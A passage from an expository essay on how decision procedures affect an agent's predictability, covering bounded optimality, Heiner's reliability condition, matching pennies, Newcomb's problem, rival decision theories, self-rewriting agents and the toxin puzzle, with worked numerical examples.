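The regress has less force if the agent doesn't choose its own way of deciding. Russell distinguishes four kinds of rationality that a designer might aim for, which *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* lists:

- A **perfectly rational** agent always takes the best act, as if calculation took no time.
- A **calculatively rational** agent eventually works out what would have been the best act when it started. A chess program that searched every possible continuation would be one, though it would never finish in time to move.
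- A **metalevel rational** agent chooses its computations as well as possible.
- A **bounded-optimal** agent runs the best program for its machine.

Russell and Wefald described an agent as bounded-optimal when its program solves "the constrained optimization problem presented by its architecture". The designer looks for the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), which is how well l does on average when it runs on machine M in the environments E. V already includes the effect of time spent calculating, because a slow program acts late and does worse.

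Suppose the van driver works for a company whose manager writes the instructions, and the traffic service charges $1 a call. On average, planning every day brings in $90, habit $81 and ringing the service first $90.50. The manager therefore tells the driver to ring first. The driver follows this instruction without asking whether the call is worth making, so no regress begins during her working day.

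The manager still had to find the best instructions, and could have wondered how long to spend looking. But the driver can follow the same instructions for many days. If the manager's work costs $50 and raises the driver's earnings by 50 cents a day, it pays for itself in 100 days. Bounded optimality therefore moves the regress to the designer and spreads the designer's effort over many decisions, but it doesn't show that the designer's own way of choosing is optimal. The same question would arise for a program that took over the designer's job. One example is the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement.

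*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Devika Subramanian, compares the move from acts to programs with the move in ethics from act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, to rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies for acting. Metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide if the designer is preparing an agent for a single decision in a single situation. They can differ when one program has to serve in many situations, much as Aumann's rule-rational agent can do worse than an act-rational one on a particular occasion. Russell and Subramanian add that many existing techniques only approximate metalevel rationality, and that there is no reason to think these approximations are the best available.

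A bounded-optimal agent is predictable from its procedure, like the chess program that anyone with a copy can run. To predict it from its goal, an observer would need to know the machine and the range of environments the designer had in mind, and then find the best program. The search could be vast, because there are 2^1000 possible programs just 1,000 bits long. The manager's instructions are easy to work out only because there are three to choose from. Several programs might also tie for best and act differently in some situations.

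Even without instructions from a designer, people can learn which ways of deciding work well. Thorstad cites the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who treat a person's choice of strategy as a form of rational metareasoning. In their model, people learn from experience to predict how well each strategy will do on a given kind of problem, and use the one with the best predicted balance of benefits and drawbacks. Thorstad adds that researchers who take this approach increasingly find that the best solution is often a simple heuristic.

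Learning of this kind lets an agent choose a strategy with little effort, because it has already done most of the work. A driver with years of experience might notice that wet Mondays are usually busy and plan a route on those days without ringing anyone or working out what a call would be worth. But her predictions depend on the days she happens to have driven. Another driver with the same goal, van and traffic service might have met mostly quiet wet Mondays and learned to go by habit on them. To predict what either driver will do on the next wet Monday, an observer would need to know something about her past.

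## When uncertainty makes rule-following the better procedure

Simple rules can save the effort of deliberating, as the van driver's habit does. Ronald Heiner gave a different reason to follow them in his 1983 paper *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*. An agent that often misjudges its situation may do better by not responding to it at all, even when responding would take no effort.

### Competence and difficulty

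Araki's *Reliability of Decision Making* (1990) explains how Heiner departs from standard decision theory, which assumes that an agent can extract all the information in a message from its environment and always choose the act with the highest utility. Heiner assumes that the messages are imperfect and that the agent uses them imperfectly. He called the difference between an agent's competence and the difficulty of its decision the C-D gap, which the standard theory assumes does not exist.

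Heiner thought that the gap between an agent's competence and the difficulty of its decisions, rather than optimising, makes behaviour regular. According to Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, a summary of his paper, agents with no gap would respond to every small change around them, which would make them extremely unpredictable to an observer. The wider the gap, the fewer actions an agent can reliably use well, and the more often it repeats itself.

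### The reliability condition

Suppose the van driver knows a short cut that is worth taking only when the main road is jammed. Each morning she has to judge whether the road is jammed, and she is sometimes wrong. Should she keep the short cut as an option or give it up?

Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out Heiner's answer, which uses five quantities:

- π is the chance that the act is right, here the chance of a jam.
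- r is the chance that the agent takes the act when it is right.
- w is the chance that the agent takes the act when it is wrong.
- g is the gain from taking it when it is right.
- l is the loss from taking it when it is wrong.

Having the short cut available gains the driver πrg a day on average and loses her (1 − π)wl. She should keep it only if

πrg − (1 − π)wl > 0.

Moving the loss to the other side and dividing by πwg gives Heiner's reliability condition:

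r/w > [(1 − π)/π] × (l/g).

The left-hand side, r/w, measures how well the agent tells the right occasions for the act from the wrong ones. The right-hand side is the lowest value of r/w at which the act is worth having.

Suppose the road is jammed on one day in ten, and the short cut gains her $10 on those days and loses her $5 on the others. The threshold is then 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. If she takes the short cut on 80 per cent of jammed days and 20 per cent of clear ones, r/w is only 4. The short cut then gains her an average of 80 cents a day and loses her 90, so she would be 10 cents a day better off without it. If she took it on only 10 per cent of clear days, r/w would be 8, and the short cut would make her an average of 35 cents a day.

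The threshold rises quickly as the right occasions become rarer. Even the driver with the better judgement should give up the short cut if the road is jammed less than one day in 17. An agent that meets Heiner's condition will therefore lack some actions that would help it in unusual circumstances. Living Economics lists businesses' slow response to infrequent shocks as one behaviour this could explain.

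A later paper, *Rule-governed behavior* (Heiner, 1990), describes a tendency to ignore relevant information even when it is free. An agent that used information perfectly would have no reason to do this, because it could always hear the news and then act as if it hadn't. But suppose the driver takes the short cut on so many clear days because she overreacts to traffic bulletins on the radio. If she can't stop herself from overreacting, she may do better if she keeps the radio off.

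### Better judgement and less regular behaviour

The driver with poorer judgement should take the main road every day, which anyone can predict, while the driver with better judgement should use both roads. The table shows the entropy of each driver's route, a measure of how varied it is, and includes a third driver who never misjudges the traffic. The last column shows the entropy that remains for an observer who can see whether the road is jammed.

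| Short cut on jammed days, if she keeps it | Short cut on clear days, if she keeps it | Best procedure | Days on the short cut | Entropy | Entropy if the observer sees the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Give it up | 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 80% | 10% | Keep it | 17% | 0.66 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 100% | 0% | Keep it | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

An observer who can't see the traffic does best to guess "main road" every day. That guess is right every time for the first driver, 83 per cent of the time for the second and 90 per cent for the third. An observer who can see the traffic is right every time for the first and third drivers, and 89 per cent of the time for the second.

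Better judgement at first makes the driver harder to predict, because it gives her a reason to use the short cut. But perfect judgement makes her easier to predict again, because she no longer takes it by mistake. Heiner's claim that a perfectly informed optimiser would be extremely unpredictable holds only if the observer can't see what the optimiser is responding to. Even then, the third driver is easier to predict than the second.

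### Stable and changeable surroundings

Earlier writers, including Max Weber and Joseph Schumpeter, traced predictable behaviour to habits that people form when their surroundings hardly change, whereas Heiner traced it to surroundings that change too much for people to follow. Langlois and the economist Thomas Miceli tried to reconcile the two views in a 1991 paper, using a model with two states of the world and three acts.

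To put invented figures on their model, suppose that a street trader can stock ice cream, umbrellas or newspapers. He makes $100 from ice cream on a dry day and from umbrellas on a wet one, but nothing if he gets the weather wrong. Newspapers bring in $60 whatever the weather. One trader reads the morning sky correctly 90 per cent of the time, so he makes $90 a day on average if he trusts it. Another reads it correctly 55 per cent of the time and would make $55. Their best procedures depend on the climate:

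| Share of dry days | Good judge of the sky | Poor judge of the sky |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Always ice cream ($95) | Always ice cream ($95) |
| 70% | Go by the sky ($90) | Always ice cream ($70) |
| 50% | Go by the sky ($90) | Always newspapers ($60) |

The good judge behaves as Weber and Schumpeter would expect. The entropy of what he stocks rises from zero in the driest climate to 0.92 bits in the middle one and one bit in the most changeable. The entropy of what the poor judge stocks is always zero, but he doesn't follow the same rule in every climate. In the most changeable one he switches from ice cream, which sells well only on dry days, to newspapers, which sell equally well every day. He has lost one of the two kinds of flexibility Langlois distinguishes, the ability to change what he does, but has gained the other, an act that works in any weather.

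An agent may have to vary its actions to get steady results. If half of all days are dry, a trader who always sells ice cream makes $100 on dry days and nothing on wet ones. To make $100 every day, he would have to predict the weather perfectly and change his stock to match. This illustrates the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Langlois sums up as "the only way to fight entropy is with entropy." A room thermostat likewise keeps the temperature steady by varying the heating. A trader who always sells newspapers has steady takings without changing his stock, but he makes $40 a day less than one who predicts the weather perfectly.

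Langlois and Miceli suggest that the third act in their model could also stand for paying to find out the state of the world. Suppose the trader can buy an exact weather forecast for $40. He will always stock the right goods and have $60 left, as much as he would make from newspapers, so the calculation is the same. However, an observer who can't see the forecast will find him much harder to predict. In the changeable climate he now sells ice cream on half of all days and umbrellas on the other half, so the entropy of his stock is one bit instead of zero, even though he always follows the rule "buy the forecast".

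### Whether more uncertainty means more regular behaviour

Heiner's conclusion also depends on his assumption that an agent's judgement gets worse as its surroundings become more volatile. If the trader can't get newspapers but reads the sky correctly 90 per cent of the time in every climate, more changeable weather only makes his behaviour less regular.

Even with this assumption, Langlois and Miceli show that the agent may switch back and forth between following a rule and using its judgement. For instance, the trader's judgement might deteriorate like this:

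| Share of dry days | How often he reads the sky correctly | Best procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | Go by the sky |
| 70% | 68% | Always ice cream |
| 50% | 60% | Go by the sky |

As the weather becomes more changeable, the agent becomes first more predictable and then less. Langlois and Miceli think the reverse is more typical, with behaviour regular in stable surroundings, less regular in moderately volatile ones, and regular again in very volatile ones.

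The return to regular behaviour is hard to explain if the trader sells only ice cream and umbrellas. When half of all days are dry, sticking to either one earns him $50 a day on average. He would prefer that to using his own judgement only if he misread the sky more than half the time. But if he knew he did, he could stock the opposite of what he judged best and usually be right. If he can also sell newspapers, he will give up on his judgement when it is right less than 60 per cent of the time. Heiner's effect therefore seems most likely where the agent has a safe act available, or one that is nearly always right, like the driver's main road.

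In *Predictable behavior*, a comment on Heiner's paper, Bookstaber and Langsam (1985) objected to another part of his set-up. According to Langlois and Miceli, Heiner assumes that the chance that an act is right depends only on the environment, while Bookstaber and Langsam think it should also depend on what the agent can perceive.

### Whether Heiner's agent is an optimiser

Heiner presents his theory as an alternative to optimising, but its reliability condition compares expected payoffs. A driver who can't reliably pick the better road on a given morning still optimises her procedure if she gives up the short cut because she would earn 10 cents a day more without it.

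Some animals follow inflexible rules and fail to adjust even to changes that they could have predicted. In *On the optimality of coarse behavior rules*, Bookstaber and Langsam (1985) show that such behaviour is an optimal response to a type of uncertainty that they call "extended uncertainty". They connect it with cases in which foraging animals seem to fall short of the best policy. They say that the behaviour will be more rigid, but only "possibly more predictable".

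Whether the agent actually optimises its procedure makes a practical difference. Suppose the driver with the poorer judgement overrates herself and keeps the short cut as an option. She will take it on 26 per cent of days, and the entropy of her route will be 0.83 bits. If she optimised her procedure, she would give up the short cut, and the entropy would fall to zero.

But she would find it hard to tell that her judgement is too poor. With the figures above, the short cut stops being worthwhile once she takes it by mistake on about 18 per cent of clear days, and she actually does so on 20 per cent. She would need records of more than a thousand days of driving to be reasonably sure that her rate is above 18 per cent, and 10 cents a day may not be worth the trouble of keeping them.

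Langlois points out that Heiner's argument can rely on selection, without anyone having to calculate anything. Agents that keep too many acts available do worse than their rivals, so they lose resources, disappear or start to imitate those rivals. Langlois adds that this argument needs the same caution as other selection arguments. One reason for caution is that a company could employ the driver for years without noticing a loss of 10 cents a day.

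To predict that the driver with the poorer judgement will never use the short cut, an observer has to know how good her judgement is and that she or somebody else has taken it into account.

### Firms that forecast their own sales

In *Rational Heuristics?*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues used a simulated economy to test whether refined methods beat simple rules when the surroundings keep changing. The economy had 200 firms making consumer goods, 50 firms making machines for them, and ten banks. New inventions kept changing which firms were competitive. Each consumer-goods firm had to forecast demand for its own product. It lost customers if it forecast too little demand and was left with unsold stock if it forecast too much.

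The simplest rule was to expect the same demand as last time. Another, the adaptive rule, moved the previous forecast 65 per cent of the way towards actual demand, so a firm that forecast 100 and sold 120 would next forecast 113. These two rules did about equally well, with average squared errors of 0.072 and 0.069. Firms that expected recent changes to continue did worse, and those that projected changes forward strongly had nearly eight times the error of the simplest rule.

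Dosi and colleagues then let firms learn. Once a firm had enough data, it replaced the fixed figure of 65 per cent with an estimate of the best figure, based on its own sales and a standard statistical method. The learning firms had an average squared error of 0.685, compared with 0.082 for firms in the same economy that still used the fixed figure. Unemployment was about four and a half times as high as when every firm used the simplest rule. The learners' errors also grew as they used more data.

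The firms using the fixed figure were younger than the learners, so this comparison wasn't quite fair. In another experiment, firms old enough to learn had an even chance of learning or keeping the adaptive rule. The learners were less profitable, and 97 per cent of the firms in the bottom tenth by market share were learners. When firms could instead pick whichever method had just given the smaller error, the share of learners fell from 79 to 31 per cent and the average error fell by 88 per cent.

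Dosi and colleagues say the learners failed because they fitted a straight-line relationship to an economy that inventions kept disrupting. Making inventions smaller and less frequent reduced the learners' error only from 0.69 to 0.58. The learners also made the economy less stable. The error of firms using the adaptive rule rose from 0.069 when every firm used it to 0.082 when some firms were learning.

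These results support the idea behind Heiner's condition, that a more responsive procedure can do worse than a crude one, but they don't show that simple rules are always better. Dosi and colleagues deliberately modelled an economy that is hard to learn about, and they leave open whether a more advanced method would do better. They also accept that a single firm might gain from more sophisticated forecasting if all the others kept to simple rules.

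The simulations are weaker evidence about predictability. Dosi and colleagues cite Heiner and describe simple rules as a source of predictable behaviour, but what they measured was how well the firms could forecast their sales, not how well anyone could forecast the firms. In one experiment, firms chose among five simple rules according to how accurate each had been. They never settled on one rule, and all five stayed in use throughout. An observer who knew that every firm wanted accurate forecasts still couldn't have said which rule a particular firm was using. (This was partly built in, because the firms chose at random, with odds that depended only mildly on past accuracy.)

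## Choosing a procedure when others are predicting the agent

When people try to forecast an agent they deal with, their actions depend on what they expect it to do. The agent's best procedure may therefore be the hardest one to forecast or the easiest, depending on how those people use their forecasts.

### When others profit from forecasting the agent

In the game of matching pennies, two players, Ann and Bob, each show one side of a coin at the same time. Bob wins a dollar from Ann if the sides match, and Ann wins a dollar from Bob if they differ. If Ann always shows heads, Bob will soon do the same and win every round. Alternating between heads and tails is no better, because any pattern that Bob can work out costs her a dollar a round.

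Ann can avoid this with a mixed strategy, choosing between acts at random with fixed probabilities. If she shows heads with probability p, she expects 1 − 2p dollars a round when Bob shows heads and 2p − 1 when he shows tails. At p = 0.6, Bob can show heads every time and win 20 cents a round on average. The only value of p at which he gains nothing from knowing her strategy is ½. The same is true of Bob's strategy, so the game has one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone), in which both toss a fair coin.

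Ann's choices have an entropy of one bit, like the output of the firm that switches between 50 and 40 units. An observer can predict the firm's output by watching the wage, but Bob has nothing similar to watch, so he can only guess what Ann will choose, even though he knows her goal and her procedure.

Ann randomises only because Bob adapts to her. If he favoured heads and ignored what she did, she should show tails every time. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) notes that a randomised strategy can be best in some games against other agents, but that an agent facing only nature never needs one.

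The best strategy needn't be as random as a fair coin. If Bob won $3 for matching heads and the other stakes stayed at $1, Ann should show heads only a third of the time. An observer who always guessed tails would be right two-thirds of the time, but Bob couldn't exploit this, because he would win 33 cents a round on average whichever side he showed.

### When others reward an agent for what they forecast

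In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent benefits from being predictable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version with a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if not.

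Suppose the agent can bind itself to a procedure before the predictor studies it. If it binds itself to tossing a coin, we assume that the predictor can't foresee how it will land and fills the box half the time.

| Procedure | Chance that the opaque box is full | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | $500,500 |

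The coin toss that protects Ann from Bob would cost this agent almost half its winnings. With these prizes, binding oneself to take one box is better than binding oneself to take both if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

People disagree about what to do without such a binding. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so if q is the chance that it is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Causal theorists therefore take both. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. Taking one box is good news because it means the opaque box is probably full, so evidential theorists take one box.

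A causal decision theorist would still bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the prediction, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would be optimising by choosing a procedure that leads to an act it would otherwise reject.

In some variants, a causal theorist may have trouble settling on any act. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a problem in which the agent also bets on whether the prediction was right. If the agent leans towards taking one box, it comes to believe that the predictor expected this, and then prefers to take both boxes and bet that she was wrong. Ann would have the same trouble in matching pennies if she thought Bob could tell which way she was leaning, because leaning towards either side of the coin would give her a reason to show the other.

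### Policy-makers who choose afresh at every date

Governments face similar problems even without an unusual predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes cases in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice seems right on its own. Kydland and Prescott showed that this can happen to a government that wants the best for society and knows exactly what effects its policies will have.

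In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but if people do build there, its best response is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the protection. They would not have built there if the law had forbidden it, or if they had believed that the government would never protect the houses. The plan to leave the flood plain unprotected is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is best when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

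Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment is

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*,

where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Inflation therefore reduces unemployment only when it is higher than people expect. To put invented figures on this, let λ be 1 and u* be 5 per cent, and let the loss to society be unemployment plus one eighth of the square of inflation. Whatever people expect, the government then minimises the loss by choosing 4 per cent inflation.

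| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 0% | 4% | 1% | 3 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 7 |
| 4% | 0% | 9% | 9 |

The government would like to reach the second row, but people who know how it chooses will expect 4 per cent inflation, so it ends up in the third row, with a loss of 7. If it had bound itself to stable prices and people had known this, the loss would have been 5.

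Both governments are completely predictable, since an observer can forecast the first from its goal and the second from its rule. Binding helps by changing which policy people predict, not by making policy easier to predict. Heiner's agents follow rules because they misjudge their circumstances, but Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a government that never misjudges its own. The argument also holds if people forecast policy imperfectly, so long as they have some idea how policy responds to events.

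If the government has to learn how the economy works, choosing its policy afresh each time may make that policy less regular. Each change of policy changes how people behave, so the government has to re-estimate its model and adjust its policy again. Kydland and Prescott found that this process usually settled on a policy, but a worse one than the government could have chosen. In some plausible economies it never settled, and the government's efforts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

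### An agent that designs its successor

An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure can bind itself without a law. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask what procedure an agent using causal decision theory would choose for itself.

In their example, someone is about to copy the agent, and the two copies will play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both copies run the same program, so they will certainly act alike. A causal theorist still defects, because its act has no effect on its copy's. If p is the chance that the copy cooperates, defecting is worth 2p + 1 and cooperating is worth 2p. The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that this is the same puzzle as Newcomb's, with each prisoner's act serving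 as the prediction of the other's.

If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, since this causes both copies to cooperate and earns it 2 instead of 1. If its only chance comes after the copying, it won't, even though its goal and its theory are the same, because by then rewriting itself has no effect on the other copy.

More generally, a causal theorist would choose a successor that cooperates with predictions the rewriting can influence and treats all others as fixed. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that in Newcomb's problem, this successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both boxes if she examined the agent that wrote it.

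To see why the timing matters, imagine two agents that follow causal decision theory and have the same goal. Each can rewrite itself once, and the predictor examines both at ten o'clock.

| Time of rewriting | What the predictor examines | What the successor takes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine o'clock | The successor | One box | $990,000 |
| Eleven o'clock | The original agent | Both boxes | $11,000 |

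An observer who knows what both agents want and which theory they started with can't predict what either will do without knowing when it rewrote itself. If the predictor examined both agents again at noon for a new game, both would take one box. An agent that kept the original theory would have taken both boxes each time, so the late agent's behaviour became less uniform when it improved itself.

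A predictor can also make its prediction after the agent rewrites itself, but base it on information from before the rewrite. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus.

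If the agent made itself refuse all such demands, the researcher could work out from its original program that it would do this, and would leave it alone. But an agent that follows causal decision theory regards the researcher's forecast as fixed, because he bases it on a program that the agent can no longer change. It expects him to release the virus even if it rewrites itself, and it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it doesn't rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses.

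One reply to the objection that perfect predictors are rare is that imperfect ones raise the same problem. For instance, if the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma matches the agent's act 90 per cent of the time, agents that cooperate get an average payoff of 1.8 and those that defect get 1.2. Programmers who know a system's inner workings might be able to predict it this well.

### Theories that would choose themselves

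These examples show that causal decision theory is not reflectively stable, since an agent using it to choose a procedure would often choose a different one. Evidential decision theory does better in Newcomb's problem, but it isn't stable either. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift if it will pay her $1,000 in the city. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of being left behind at $1,000,000.

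If the driver has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the agent, an agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one that wouldn't loses $990,000. Once in the city, however, a causal theorist sees that paying would only cause it to lose $1,000. An evidential theorist already knows that it is safe, so it would treat paying as evidence only of that loss. Neither would pay, and both can foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay. If they could, both would bind themselves to paying while still in the desert.

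Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one system can compute. An agent following the theory chooses the output that would be best, given everything that depends on it. A good predictor's model of the agent will give the same answer as the agent, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore compares an expected $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, and takes one. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, it pays the driver.

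| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Once in the city | Would it want to bind itself beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Refuses to pay | Yes, in both cases |
| Evidential | Takes one box | Refuses to pay | Yes, in the desert |
| Functional | Takes one box | Pays | No |

A functional theorist already acts as it would have bound itself to act, so in these cases it has no reason to change its procedure. It would take one box whether it had last reflected at nine o'clock or at eleven, and this makes it easier to predict than the causal theorist's successor. (It should presumably still toss a coin against Bob, because any fixed choice would lose.)

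Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines this idea with sticking to a policy, meaning a plan chosen in advance for what to do on each possible observation. Soares and Fallenstein show that sticking to a policy isn't enough alone. A causal theorist that did so would refuse ordinary blackmail, because it would see that a policy of refusing deters blackmailers. But it would still pay in the retro blackmail case, where it thinks its policy can't affect the researcher's forecast.

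The stable theories don't fully settle how an agent should compare two acts. An agent using functional decision theory has to imagine its decision function giving an output that it doesn't in fact give, which is like imagining a different answer to 6288 + 1048. Nobody had a satisfactory account of how to do this when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, and they called that the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. It is clear what the agent should imagine in simple cases, but in harder ones, such as when a predictor knows only some of its habits, an observer who knows that it follows the theory may not be able to work out what it will do.

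Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. But this kind of stability is easy to achieve, since the firm that approves whatever it already does has it too. Their case rests more on the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory get better results, and whether better results make an act rational is disputed.

### Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

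In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention. You can keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

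Drinking the toxin for a million dollars would be well worth it. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know this at midnight, you will find it hard to form the intention to drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a solution he called resolute choice. A myopic chooser takes each decision as it comes, and a sophisticated one foresees what it will later want and may pay to bind itself. A resolute chooser makes a plan and carries it out because it made the plan. It would intend to drink, collect the money and then drink, without having to bind itself. Gustafsson assumes in his money-pump arguments that this is irrational, because he judges each choice only by what the agent can still get.

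David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion about promises. People who are bad at hiding their intentions do better if they are trustworthy, because others will then make agreements with them. Gauthier argued that if a disposition is good for us, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself is bad for us. On this view, whether an act is rational depends on the disposition behind it, much as it depends on the rule in Aumann's rule-rationality.

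In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In one of his cases, you and I are on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. You threaten to set off a bomb whenever I disobey you, so I make myself ignore all threats, which is my best hope of staying free. But in a momentary lapse, you threaten to kill us both unless I give you a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to call keeping the coconut rational.

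Gauthier revised his view to avoid such cases. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that it is not rational to carry out an intention if we expect this to leave us worse off than if we had never formed it. A hitchhiker who pays the driver passes this test, since he would be dead if he had never formed the intention to pay. So does someone who drinks the toxin for a million dollars. Ignoring the threat about the coconut fails the test, unless the agent's disposition to ignore threats did him a great deal of good in the past. Parfit therefore adds that this disposition once saved the agent's life and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. The agent has gained overall from ignoring threats, but dying now for a coconut still seems irrational.

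Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by considering only whether the disposition is good to have now. But then he could no longer defend keeping a promise when the other person has already done their part and would never find out that we had broken it.

Parfit also argues that Gauthier's view would not be true just because believing it was useful. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only agents called Bertie who wear a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would still be false. Lewis similarly argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack, if the intention prevents the attack, without it being rational to retaliate.

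In Newcomb's problem, evidential theorists ask causal theorists why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", so he never had a choice about whether to get the million. But he admits that this won't persuade an evidential theorist. If a predictor announces that she has rewarded people for a certain choice, that choice becomes good news and therefore rational by evidential standards, so she can't openly reward choices that are irrational by those standards. Lewis calls the dispute a standoff.

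Yudkowsky and Soares add that the predictor penalises agents only for the act she expects, not for how they reason. This answers the complaint that the problem is unfair, but not Lewis's point that, by the time of the choice, nothing the agent does can fill the box. Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* argues that causal theorists should take one box and drink the toxin after all, if their model of the decision includes how their own beliefs, desires and intentions cause their acts.

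Parfit and Gauthier agree about which dispositions are worth having, so an agent that can bind itself may end up with the same procedure whichever of them it believes. Their disagreement matters to an observer when the agent can't bind itself, as in the toxin puzzle. Suppose two people both want the million dollars and would willingly be ill for a day to get it. The one who accepts McClennen's view may be able to intend to drink the toxin, and will then get the money and be ill for a day. The one who accepts Parfit's view expects not to drink it, so the scanner will probably find no intention to drink and they will get nothing.

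## Whether an agent can predict and trust its future self

In the toxin puzzle, people's winnings depend on how they predict their own behaviour. An agent that changes its decision procedure must also predict what it will do after the change. Logic sets some limits on such predictions, whoever makes them.

### Agents that defy a forecast

Suppose that Ann, from the game of matching pennies, has resolved to do the opposite of whatever anyone tells her she will do. If Bob tells her that she will show heads, she shows tails, so any prediction he tells her will be wrong. He can still know what she will do and forecast it correctly if he keeps the forecast from her.

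The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a forecast secret from someone does not always make her predictable. Ann may know everything that Bob knows about her and be able to reason from it. If his information implies that she will show heads, she can work this out and show tails. So his information either contains a mistake or implies no forecast. If Ann tossed a coin, Bob would still have a half chance of being right, but working out his forecast would let her win every round. Scriven assumes that she cares more about surprising Bob than about any other difference between her options. He also thinks her choice could have causes that we can trace afterwards, so determinism does not imply that everything is predictable.

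Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes that Ann and Bob can both finish their calculations. Bob has to work out what Ann will do, including how she will work out his forecast, and she has to work out how he will reach it. Suppose each needs at least one more hour of computing time than the other has. If Bob has b hours and Ann has a, he finishes only if b ≥ a + 1 and she finishes only if a ≥ b + 1, which can't both be true. If Bob has 5 hours and Ann has 3, he finishes and she doesn't, so his forecast is right. If he has 3 and she has 5, he can only guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be somebody it can't predict, but they deny that there could be somebody whom no predictor can predict.

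A similar argument about computer programs, known as a diagonal argument, leads to the same place. Let F be a program that reads the description of any other program and forecasts whether that program will print "heads" or "tails". We can then write a program D that does the following:

1. It obtains a copy of its own description.
2. It runs F on that description.
3. It prints the opposite of F's forecast.

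F's forecast about D is therefore wrong, unless F runs forever and never gives one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) names Kleene's recursion theorem as the standard tool for building programs like D, whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. Keeping F's forecast private makes no difference, because D runs its own copy of F. Anybody with enough time can predict D by running a copy of it, but a program written to do this for every case would have its own version of D, which it would fail to predict.

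*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a stronger claim, that a free agent can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its circumstances, and even if it doesn't choose at random. The diagonal argument supports a weaker claim, because which agent can't be predicted depends on who is predicting. It also applies only to agents that work out a forecast in order to defy it, so it doesn't limit how well anyone can predict the firm's output or the van driver's route.

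Even a public forecast can come true if the forecaster allows for its effect, as Simon showed for elections. Suppose 60 per cent of voters would support a candidate without a published forecast, but she loses one percentage point for every five by which the forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of p per cent then leads to a vote of 60 − (p − 50)/5, which equals p when p is 58⅓. Scriven replied that this can fail if voters react suddenly. If 55 per cent support the candidate, but a tenth of the electorate deserts her whenever a forecast puts her above 50, then no published forecast is accurate, because every forecast above 50 leads to a vote of 45 per cent and every other forecast leads to 55.

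### Predicting a choice while making it

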